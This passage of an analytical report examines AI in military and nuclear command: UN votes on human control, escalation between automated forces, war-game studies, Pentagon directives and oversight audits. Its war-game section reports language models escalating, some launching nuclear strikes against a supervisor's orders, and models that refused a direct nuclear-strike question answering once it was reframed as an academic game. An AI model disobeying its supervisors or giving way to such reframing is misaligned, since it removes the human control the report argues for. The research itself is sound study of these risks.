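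Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who knows that his forces can retaliate after his death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so he can wait to see whether the missiles are real. The argument is good as far as the leader's decision is concerned, and it applies to Britain's letters as well. But Perimeter also makes a second error possible, in which the system wrongly registers the leaders as dead. Requiring it to detect nuclear explosions guards against this much better than relying on a warning of missiles in flight would, provided that the General Staff switches the system on only in a crisis and the sensors work.

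### Pledges to keep people in control

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain have gone further and promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States joined them in using that wording in 2022. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) takes note of the American-Chinese and French-British promises.

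Mexico proposed this resolution, and the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, the opponents included Argentina and Burundi as well as nuclear-armed states. Governments were much warier about nuclear command than about military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that a more general resolution on military AI passed the same committee by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions.

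The full Assembly adopted the nuclear resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The resolution, which isn't legally binding, demands human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using the weapons.

No nuclear-armed state voted for the text. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the opponents, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. France and Britain voted against a text that repeated their own promise. They and the United States objected that it didn't reflect the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason. Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter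 among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text didn't account for differences in how countries run these systems and how much they disclose.

Mennesson and Harjani think the resolution still matters because it sets an expectation governments will have to answer to, and because it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) gives more weight to the nuclear powers' rivalry and uneven commitments. The votes support the more sceptical reading for now, since the states that would have to change their behaviour declined to support the resolution.

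On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that had joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that the countries expressly mentioned early warning systems when they warned about AI. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

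### Why a promise about the decision leaves out the warning

Biden and Xi promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. A president who launches because software wrongly reported an attack has still kept that promise, because he made the decision himself. He has also kept it if software ranked his options and he picked the top one, or if software estimated that he had four minutes left when he had ten.

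Amoroso and colleagues note that nuclear-armed states haven't ruled out using AI to identify missile launches, detect preparations for a launch or select a response. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy to link sensors and commanders across all the services and use AI to organize and analyse the incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. AI could therefore affect what the president and his advisers hear, though this doesn't mean that it will control nuclear weapons.

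Even very accurate warning software could mislead them, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose it always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If a real attack came on one day in 100,000, the software would raise about ten false alarms for each real one. Mennesson and Harjani point out that developers also have little data for training and testing such software. Nobody can measure its accuracy in a real nuclear attack, and an enemy might tamper with the training data so that the software ignores certain threats.

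AI could help, for example by detecting that a pattern of missiles matches an exercise or that a sensor has a known fault. Such a check would have been useful in 1979. But software that combined satellite and radar data into a single confidence score could also hide disagreements between the sensors, and such disagreements exposed the earlier false alarms. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports a related warning from a forum in New York before the December 2026 conference that AI in defence systems could leave leaders with less time to weigh their options.

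The French and British wording comes closer to covering this because it includes actions that inform a decision. The UN resolution is broader still, demanding control over the whole command system, whereas a text in the U.S. Senate focuses on barring AI from the launch itself. But "involvement" is a low standard if it only means an officer reads a score and passes it on. Petrov was involved in that sense, and so was every officer who received the alarms of 1979 and 1980. They could recognise the errors only because they had other evidence to check.

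## Do fast automated forces make a crisis harder to stop?

A crisis is harder to control when both sides have automated forces, because each side's response can trigger the other's. Several exchanges may then pass before either government understands the first. The nuclear false alarms of the Cold War were different because they came from faults in one side's equipment while the other side was doing nothing unusual. Nobody has documented a war that began with such an exchange between automated forces, so the evidence comes from a stock market crash, theory and war games.

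### How one response triggers the next

Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones, and each has programmed its drones to return fire. A faulty sensor on one drone registers a shot that nobody fired, so the drone shoots at the other navy's nearest drone. That navy's drones detect a real attack and fire back. From then on, both systems are responding to real shots, as their designers intended. Neither navy could have measured this danger by testing its own drones, because the danger also depends on the other navy's software.

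If each response takes 30 seconds and the governments need ten minutes to work out what happened, 20 responses pass before either can give an informed order to stop. The harm depends on how large each response is compared with the one before. If this ratio is *r*, then

size of response *n* = size of the original attack × *r*ⁿ.

If automated forces respond every 30 seconds, twenty responses occur in ten minutes. Their effect depends on *r*, the size of each response divided by the size of the one before. If *r* is 0.8, the twentieth response is about 1 percent of the size of the original attack, and the exchange dies out by itself. If *r* is 1.2, the twentieth response is 38 times as large as the original attack. Slower forces would limit this growth. At five minutes per response, only two would occur in ten minutes, and the second would be 1.44 times as large as the original attack.

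A careful designer would keep *r* below 1, but each side has to estimate the attack it is answering. Suppose both systems are set to return 80 percent of the fire they receive, but both overestimate that fire by half. Then *r* is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the exchange grows even though each navy chose a cautious setting. The calculation exaggerates how far such an exchange would go, because real drones would run out of ammunition and a nearby commander might switch them off before the government understood what was happening.

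Operations that take hours give people time to catch an early mistake. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, retells a CNN report about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, apparently from the spring of 2026. An American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to process information about the ship, and the resulting report wrongly said it was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found the error. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, a person could stop the operation because a boarding takes time to prepare.

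### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs have already reacted to one another faster than people could follow. On 6 May 2010, American shares lost $862 billion in value in 20 minutes, according to Bloomberg data cited by ForexLive (2010), a trading news site. The fall began in the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The staffs of the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that a fund manager had used a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts. The program kept its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

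Fast trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, mostly to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster, even though there were few new buyers. The timeline follows the regulators' findings, some of which are cited from FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
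| 2:32 p.m. | The fund manager's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-Mini price falls by more than 5 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast trading firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses E-Mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise |
| 2:51 | The fund manager's program stops selling |
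| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The pause lasted five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said it brought buyers back by giving traders a chance to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the SEC (2010) also dates the start of the rebound to the pause in its slides. The fund manager's program went on selling for more than five minutes afterwards, as prices rose. The pause seems to have interrupted the reactions between programs without stopping the selling that had set them off.

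The five-second pause in E-Mini trading worked partly because nothing had happened to justify such a steep fall. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that a committee advising the regulators thought five seconds might be too short if major news were driving prices down. The pause also covered only the E-Mini. At about the same time, buyers disappeared from the market for many individual shares, some of which sold for a penny.

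Many people were also looking at old information. For more than five minutes starting at 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 or more seconds late, while its private feeds were delayed by an average of 0.008 seconds, according to ForexLive. A government following a clash between automated forces could face a similar delay, because the weapons would react to their own sensors while ministers waited for reports.

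The exchange could pause trading because every E-Mini order passed through its computers, so it stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment. No institution controls both sides' weapons in a war. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it can't disable either side's weapons, and any of its five permanent members can veto the demand. Each side has to stop itself, and the side that stops first risks being hit while it waits. Stock exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of the worst trades afterward, but deaths from an attack can't be reversed.

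### Why both sides might delegate anyway

Two governments could both prefer to keep people in charge of their forces and still both hand the decisions to machines. A simple game illustrates this. The payoffs are invented. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is country A's.

| | B keeps humans deciding | B delegates to machines |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans deciding** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
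| **A delegates to machines** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps humans deciding, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by not delegating. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by not delegating. A is therefore better off delegating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both delegate and get 2 each, though they would each get 3 if neither delegated.

Accidents can change the result. Suppose the risk of accidents with its own machines cuts a country's payoff for delegating alone from 4 to 2.5. If B keeps humans deciding, A now does better by doing the same, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual delegation is still an equilibrium too, because a country that kept humans deciding against a faster enemy would still get only 1.

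The outcome now depends on what each country expects of the other. If A believes there is a probability *q* that B will keep humans deciding, then doing the same is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*) to A, and delegating is worth 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Keeping humans deciding is better when *q* is more than two thirds. If accidents also cut the payoff from mutual delegation from 2 to 1.5, that threshold drops to one half. If they cut it below 1, neither country should delegate, whatever it expects the other to do. A government that underestimates the risk of accidents will therefore mistake the situation for a prisoner's dilemma.

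Confidence above two thirds may be hard to reach. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They did this by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI systems have no comparable test that experts on both sides would accept. An inspector could see a console with an approval button, but the navy could switch to automatic fire after she left.

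The game treats delegation as a single choice for a whole country. In practice, governments can let machines shoot down missiles while people decide on every strike against a city or a ship. Delegation has different risks and advantages in each case, so the payoffs would differ too.

### The fear of being second

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other will, or because he thinks the other fears him. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Because of it, even a small advantage in striking first can lead to a fight that neither side wanted.

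The fear that fast automated forces make a crisis harder to stop depends on how much worse it is to be attacked than to attack first. Suppose a country would lose 20 units in a war if it struck first, 50 if its enemy did, and nothing if there were peace. If the country waits, its expected loss is 50 times the chance that the enemy attacks. Striking first looks better once that chance exceeds 20/50, or 40 percent. If automated forces let an attacker do more damage at the start, raising the loss from being struck first to 80 while the loss from striking first stays at 20, the threshold drops to 25 percent.

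In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the speed of autonomous weapons and the reduced human control over them may pressure governments to act early if they fear losing a fast war. Governments may also assume the worst about an enemy's software, because they can count its missiles in satellite images but can't see how those missiles are programmed to respond.

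Delegating can also make a threat more believable. A leader who threatens retaliation may be bluffing or may back down, but retaliation by a programmed machine doesn't depend on the leader's resolve. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. This gives governments another reason to delegate, but it also makes them less able to stop the retaliation if the threat fails.

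### How automation could buy time

The same calculation can favour automation. If better defences cut the loss from being struck first from 50 to 25, the country has no reason to strike until it thinks an attack is 80 percent likely. Its leaders can wait for better information, because waiting is less dangerous. Automated interceptors, decoys and faster warning could all have this effect.

Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 gives some support to the argument that automated defences can make restraint easier. Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles, and Israel, the United States and their partners stopped nearly all of them. Israel responded about five days later with a limited strike. American pressure also encouraged restraint, and crews flew many of the interceptors, so the case shows the value of good defences more than of automation. Still, Israel's leaders would have found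 it much harder to wait if the missiles had killed hundreds of people.

Uncrewed weapons may also make losses easier to accept. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at a late stage. He said that the strike might have killed 150 people and that this was out of proportion to the loss of a drone. On the other hand, a government may send drones to places where it wouldn't risk a pilot, which creates more incidents.

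Whether an automated response calms or worsens a crisis depends largely on what it hits. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile gives the attacker nothing new to respond to, so *r* is close to zero. A system that also fires at the launcher and kills its crew probably provokes another attack. Even a purely defensive system can alarm an enemy if it works too well, because a country that expects to stop retaliation has less to fear from striking first. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972.

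### War games with automated forces and language models

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation reported a game with human players. It was set in a future confrontation in East Asia, where the United States, China and their neighbours had large numbers of autonomous systems. Some players changed the settings on their systems to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. The players also seemed to find crewed forces better than uncrewed ones at deterring an enemy, probably because a country that puts lives at risk appears more committed. Because this was a single game, it showed one way such a crisis might unfold but not how likely that was.

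Later studies gave the leader's role to language models. Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight countries over 14 turns, with one of five models playing all eight in each run. Each turn, the models chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, although they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones. Most produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, but Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Stronger reasoning didn't prevent it, and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

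Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and more than 200 national security experts the same imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models were more aggressive in some respects and changed their behaviour more when the researchers changed the scenario. The models also behaved much the same whether they were playing pacifists or aggressive people.

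Payne, of King's College London, let the crisis develop over many turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

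In these games, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Conflicts sped up when both sides were credible, which is the opposite of what deterrence should achieve. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. No model gave way or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Payne also made the program occasionally replace a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended, so the opponent saw an attack and had to guess whether it was deliberate.

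Results differed greatly between games with and without deadlines. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of its games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won no open-ended games but three quarters of its games with a deadline, and had seemed passive until it faced defeat by a fixed date. This suggests that a test without time pressure can miss dangerous behaviour. But judging by the win rates, each model played only four to eight games in each condition. The games with deadlines also involved different kinds of crisis, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

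The wording of the task also matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment with nine models in which one fictional country has nuclear weapons and its rival has none. The researchers scripted nine rounds of escalation, let the model choose only the tenth move, and varied only the wording of the prompt. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse the same choice described differently.

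War games are useful for finding ways a crisis could go wrong and for comparing models under identical conditions, but they can't show how likely a war is. The designers decide which actions are available, how often accidents happen and what counts as winning, and a model that must win by a deadline has a reason to escalate that a real president may not have. Human players also know that nobody will die. The language model studies are narrower than the RAND game because they put a model in the leader's place, whereas armed forces mostly use such models to analyse information for people. An aggressive recommendation could still influence a hurried officer, but none of these games measured whether it would.

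### Calling the other side

A government can use a hotline to tell another that an attack was an accident, which is information that Payne's models lacked. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, partly to avoid mistakes in hurried translation. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war between Israel and its neighbours.

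A hotline call to say that an attack was an accident helps only if the other side believes it, and a deliberate attacker could make the same claim. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an attack was accidental. If every country that had an accident would call, but so would half of all deliberate attackers, a call raises the chance to only 33 percent. If the caller also visibly withdraws its forces, which every country that had an accident would do but only one deliberate attacker in 20 would, the chance rises to 83 percent. A hotline is therefore more useful when the caller can also do something that would put an attacker at a disadvantage.

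A crisis call also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even a call that connects at once takes minutes, and two automated forces could exchange fire many times in that time. The call can help prevent later exchanges, but probably not the first few.

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a new channel for communicating about incidents involving artificial intelligence. The White House confirmed it in a fact sheet reported by Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and the Chinese side confirmed it in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that each side would use the channel to alert the other to serious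 incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The channel still had no public working rules two months after the announcement. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Huxiu identified a further dispute over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. The two governments had scheduled their next talks on AI for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

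Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. The planned channel might therefore help if a company's runaway software looked like a government's cyberattack. It is less suited to a clash between drones, which the two militaries would handle.

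The Chinese and American militaries have separate talks. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, as Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported. The two sides were also drafting a memorandum on preventing accidents. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described progress as slow and reported disagreement inside the American administration.

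Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed, when they met in Shenzhen in November, that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. In the delegation game's terms, an unwritten promise may slightly raise each side's confidence in the other, but neither can check that the other is keeping it. Taken literally, the agreement would also rule out the automatic modes that American warships already use against missiles, so the two governments would have to settle which decisions it covers.

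## What do the law and military rules require of the human?

The law of armed conflict already puts duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks, and an unwritten promise between two presidents adds little to it. None of the main treaties mentions autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve each attack. The duties that matter most for human control are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but it accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

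### The duty to check and the duty to stop

Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and they must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under the same article, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

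These duties protect civilians, so they did not cover the crew of the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down. Armed forces rely on their own rules to prevent friendly fire.

Many governments take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. An officer with ten seconds to stop a missile doesn't have to make a check that takes ten minutes. But the duty also falls on planners, so a commander who gave reviewers 20 seconds to check a target that would still be there the next day could hardly argue that a longer check wasn't feasible.

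The duty to cancel, read literally, doesn't require a live override. It applies once the problem "becomes apparent", and when Britain joined the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty binds only people with the authority and practical ability to stop the attack. Artillery is considered lawful even though its crew can't recall a shell.

NATO's attack on a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, shows that a human override may be of little use. On 12 April 1999, an aircrew steered a weapon towards the bridge by video from miles away. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said that a passenger train came into view less than a second before impact, which left the crew no time to use the video link to avoid it. The crew knew about the train when they aimed a second weapon at the other end of the bridge, and they hit the train again. At least ten people died. A committee advising the prosecutor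 of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal recommended against an investigation, but its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless the second time.

The duty to choose weapons that limit civilian harm is a better legal argument for a live override. If a force has two similar munitions and an operator can call off only one of them, a commander who picks the other needs a reason, and a stronger one the longer the weapon searches. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random, once an hour on average. The chance that at least one arrives is 1.1 percent during a shell's 40-second flight and 86 percent during a two-hour search. In the longer search, the commander can learn little from a check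 before launch about who will be there when the weapon attacks.

Article 57 places the planning duties on people but doesn't specify who must cancel an attack, so a munition that broke off when its camera detected a bus could prevent some unlawful strikes without anyone watching. It would catch only the problems its designers had foreseen, and they may not have foreseen a man climbing out of a truck to surrender. On balance, the law doesn't require a live override for every weapon, but going without one becomes harder to justify as the weapon searches for longer and closer to civilians.

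### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American forces must also follow Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter issued in November 2012. Its aim, quoted in FAS's *Weapons autonomy*, is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could cause "unintended engagements", a term broad enough to include friendly fire. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. An official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive*.

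Designers must build weapons so that the people using them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to each use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A weapon has to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Engineers have to test it under realistic conditions, and operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Under the 2012 version, when an uncrewed craft lost communications, any weapon on board that was designed to attack only operator-selected targets was not allowed to select new ones.

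The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis published at West Point, interprets the standard to mean that people must keep the ability to override a weapon when necessary. This seems to overstate what the standard requires. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows that the definition of an autonomous weapon "includes, but is not limited to" weapons that operators can override. The Pentagon can therefore approve a weapon that nobody can override, if it stays within its limits and passes the reviews.

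Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before forces receive them. The 2023 text exempts several groups.

| Kind of weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Attacks only targets or groups of targets that an operator selected | No |
| Defends a crewed ship, vehicle or base against objects in a time-critical or saturation attack, under an operator's supervision | No |
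| Defends a deployed uncrewed craft against objects, under an operator's supervision | No |
| Uses non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes |

A saturation attack uses too many missiles or drones for the defenders to handle one at a time. The exemption for defence against such attacks makes sense, because waiting for a person could mean losing the ship, and the targets are usually unmanned. But the supervisors of these weapons have the least time to notice a mistake. The Patriot accidents happened in this kind of defence, and the restriction to objects wouldn't by itself have protected the airmen, because a jet is an object even with a pilot inside. Exempt weapons still have to pass testing and legal review. For weapons that aren't exempt, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review,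 in cases of urgent military need.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on artificial intelligence in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS.

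The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon didn't appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine that April.

NSPM-11 gives some idea of what an update might contain. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct them when necessary. A veto or an override would satisfy this requirement, and switching a weapon off after its first mistaken attack would too, if the requirement is read loosely. The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force or set a minimum time for people to act. It does require testing and instructs the Pentagon to adopt systems that respect the chain of command.

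In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Marine Corps veteran, objected to a rapid rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he argued weaker reviews would make friendly fire and civilian deaths more likely, and that a host country might respond by restricting American bases or flights. An enemy could then manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. His argument should matter even to officials who care mainly about military advantage, because losing access to an airfield may outweigh the weapon's benefits.

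The CSIS analysis argues for changing the directive so that the Pentagon treats the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's categories depend on who selects the target, so software that proposes hundreds of targets for an officer to approve doesn't make a weapon autonomous, even if she approves them all without reading them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update to the definitions.

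The April targeting doctrine shows that the military's planners are leaning towards less human control. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and it envisages a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans would then move from approving actions to vetoing or overriding them. A new chapter on the future of targeting adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

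A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This reply about present practice is compatible with the chapter, which is about the future. But a Phalanx gun in automatic mode does select and strike targets, so the official must either not count the gun as AI or not count shooting down a missile as a critical decision.

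The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use. The document also adds material on preventing civilian harm. A chapter about the future doesn't authorize any particular weapon, but it can influence what the services buy and how they train, both of which are hard to reverse.

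### What Congress and its auditors found missing

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put more of this into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the committee's draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists what a weapon needs to satisfy it. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or terminate its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. They must receive enough data to monitor it, and the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

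This would make an override a general requirement rather than one way of satisfying the directive. The draft doesn't specify how much time the operator must have, so a stop button that gave her two seconds might pass. Nobody can intervene in an attack by a drone that has lost its radio link, so the Pentagon would also have to decide whether a drone that aborts by itself meets the requirement.

The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help fill a gap in the Patriot record, which includes the friendly aircraft that crews hit but not the mistaken shots they stopped. The Pentagon's test office would have to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

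The draft prohibits the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of nuclear weapons, much like the pledges several nuclear powers have made. It doesn't prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, though Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that ban in a separate bill. It also doesn't reject autonomous weapons in general, since the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them.

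The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive, but leaves the details to the department. The Arms Control Association thought it was uncertain whether the Senate language would become law. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still described the final bill as unsettled, and no version appears to have become law by early December. Until one does, the secretary of defense can change the American requirements for human judgment without asking Congress.

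Rules also need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance on responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 uses of AI across the department. In April 2026 the Pentagon had yet to complete 29 of the 64 tasks it set itself in 2022, and the office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council for sharing solutions between the services didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased problems they faced during that time.

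The auditors also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the responsible AI guidelines. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects out of 378 can't represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage, but the three officials' uncertainty matters because monitoring is half of what NSPM-11 means by controllability.

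Alissa Czyz, the director of the review, pointed out that the guidelines come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but hadn't carried them out by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about interceptors on a ship under attack, but the argument is weaker for an office with seven empty posts, because filling them would cost little and wouldn't delay the use of any weapon.

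### Anthropic's refusal

The most public dispute over these rules has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the Pentagon insisted that the contract allow "any lawful use".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better models could remove the first objection, but the second could apply even to a perfect machine. Anthropic didn't object to all military use, and American forces used its models in the war on Iran.

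The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should make decisions about the use of force because they answer to the public for it, and a company doesn't. It also worries that if a contract left doubt about whether a missile defence counted as an autonomous weapon, a commander would have no time to ask the company's lawyers during an attack. NSPM-11 reflects this concern by requiring that no company be able to disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on.

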